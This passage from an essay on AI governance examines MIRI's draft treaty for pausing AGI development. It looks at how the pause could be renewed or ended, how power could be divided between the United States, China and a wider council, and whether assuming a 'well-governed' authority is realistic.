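An expiry date is the most direct protection against endless postponement, but MIRI's draft treaty has none. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the ban, so either could keep it in place for ever. If the treaty expired unless both renewed it, either could end it by refusing, perhaps at an especially dangerous moment and with years' worth of unused chips available. A larger council could avoid both problems by renewing the pause for a year or two at a time with a two-thirds majority, and by keeping limits on the speed of development after the pause ended.

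The authority could also decide in advance. In the swimmer example, people who had to decide a year ahead would choose to launch. They could commit to launching unless new evidence showed that the system was more dangerous than they had thought.

Published conditions for resuming would help only if somebody could tell when the world had met them. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus on methods, and strong controls on misuse. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and people may never solve unemployment, so a government that wanted to keep the ban could always find an unmet condition.

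Making the authority justify each extension would be safer. For example, it might have to show that another year of research would probably cut the launch risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, which is roughly the break-even point if AGI would prevent every death. Citizens who cared about later generations could choose a lower figure. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so the authority could still exaggerate. But it would have to defend its estimate in public every year, and outside scientists could challenge it.

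MIRI's draft divides power to some extent. The technical body would have no intelligence service, and the United States and China would each check compliance independently. They could also install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. These arrangements would make it hard for either country to dominate the other but would do little to protect everyone else. The two countries could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. Adding members to the council would make collusion harder, but it would also make deadlock more likely.

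Divided powers may matter most when the pause ends. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, the kind of project that Forethought thinks could become a world government. An organisation that only prevents people from building AGI controls inspectors and some confiscated chips, but one that builds AGI might soon control a superintelligence. Different people should therefore run the two organisations, and countries would need to agree who will control the new system before anyone starts building it.

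### Whether "well-governed" assumes too much

The imaginary world government knows the risks, serves everyone, can enforce a delay everywhere and can end it. MIRI's draft, the most detailed proposal for a real authority, falls short on all four counts. Nobody would know how risky it would be to launch AGI, two countries would make the decisions, inspectors might miss a site with 1,000 chips, and one of those countries could prevent the ban from ending. A critic could fairly say that "well-governed" takes the hardest part of the problem for granted. If people knew how to create such a government, they would already have solved much of what makes AGI dangerous.

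This is a good objection to using the thought experiment to argue for a world government. The best reply is that bad government is also a problem if nobody slows down. Unless AGI is beyond anyone's control, somebody will control it when it arrives, and a government too corrupt to run a pause is also too corrupt to be trusted with superintelligence. To compare fairly, we should assume the same flawed governments with and without a slowdown, and ask whether they would do better with more time.

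Governments can become worse during a delay. Enforcement would give them new powers immediately, while the benefits of safety research would come later, if at all. The case for trusting them to enforce a slowdown is therefore stronger for modest measures than for ambitious ones. Monitoring the largest data centres for two years would require far less trust in governments than policing every AI researcher for fifty years.
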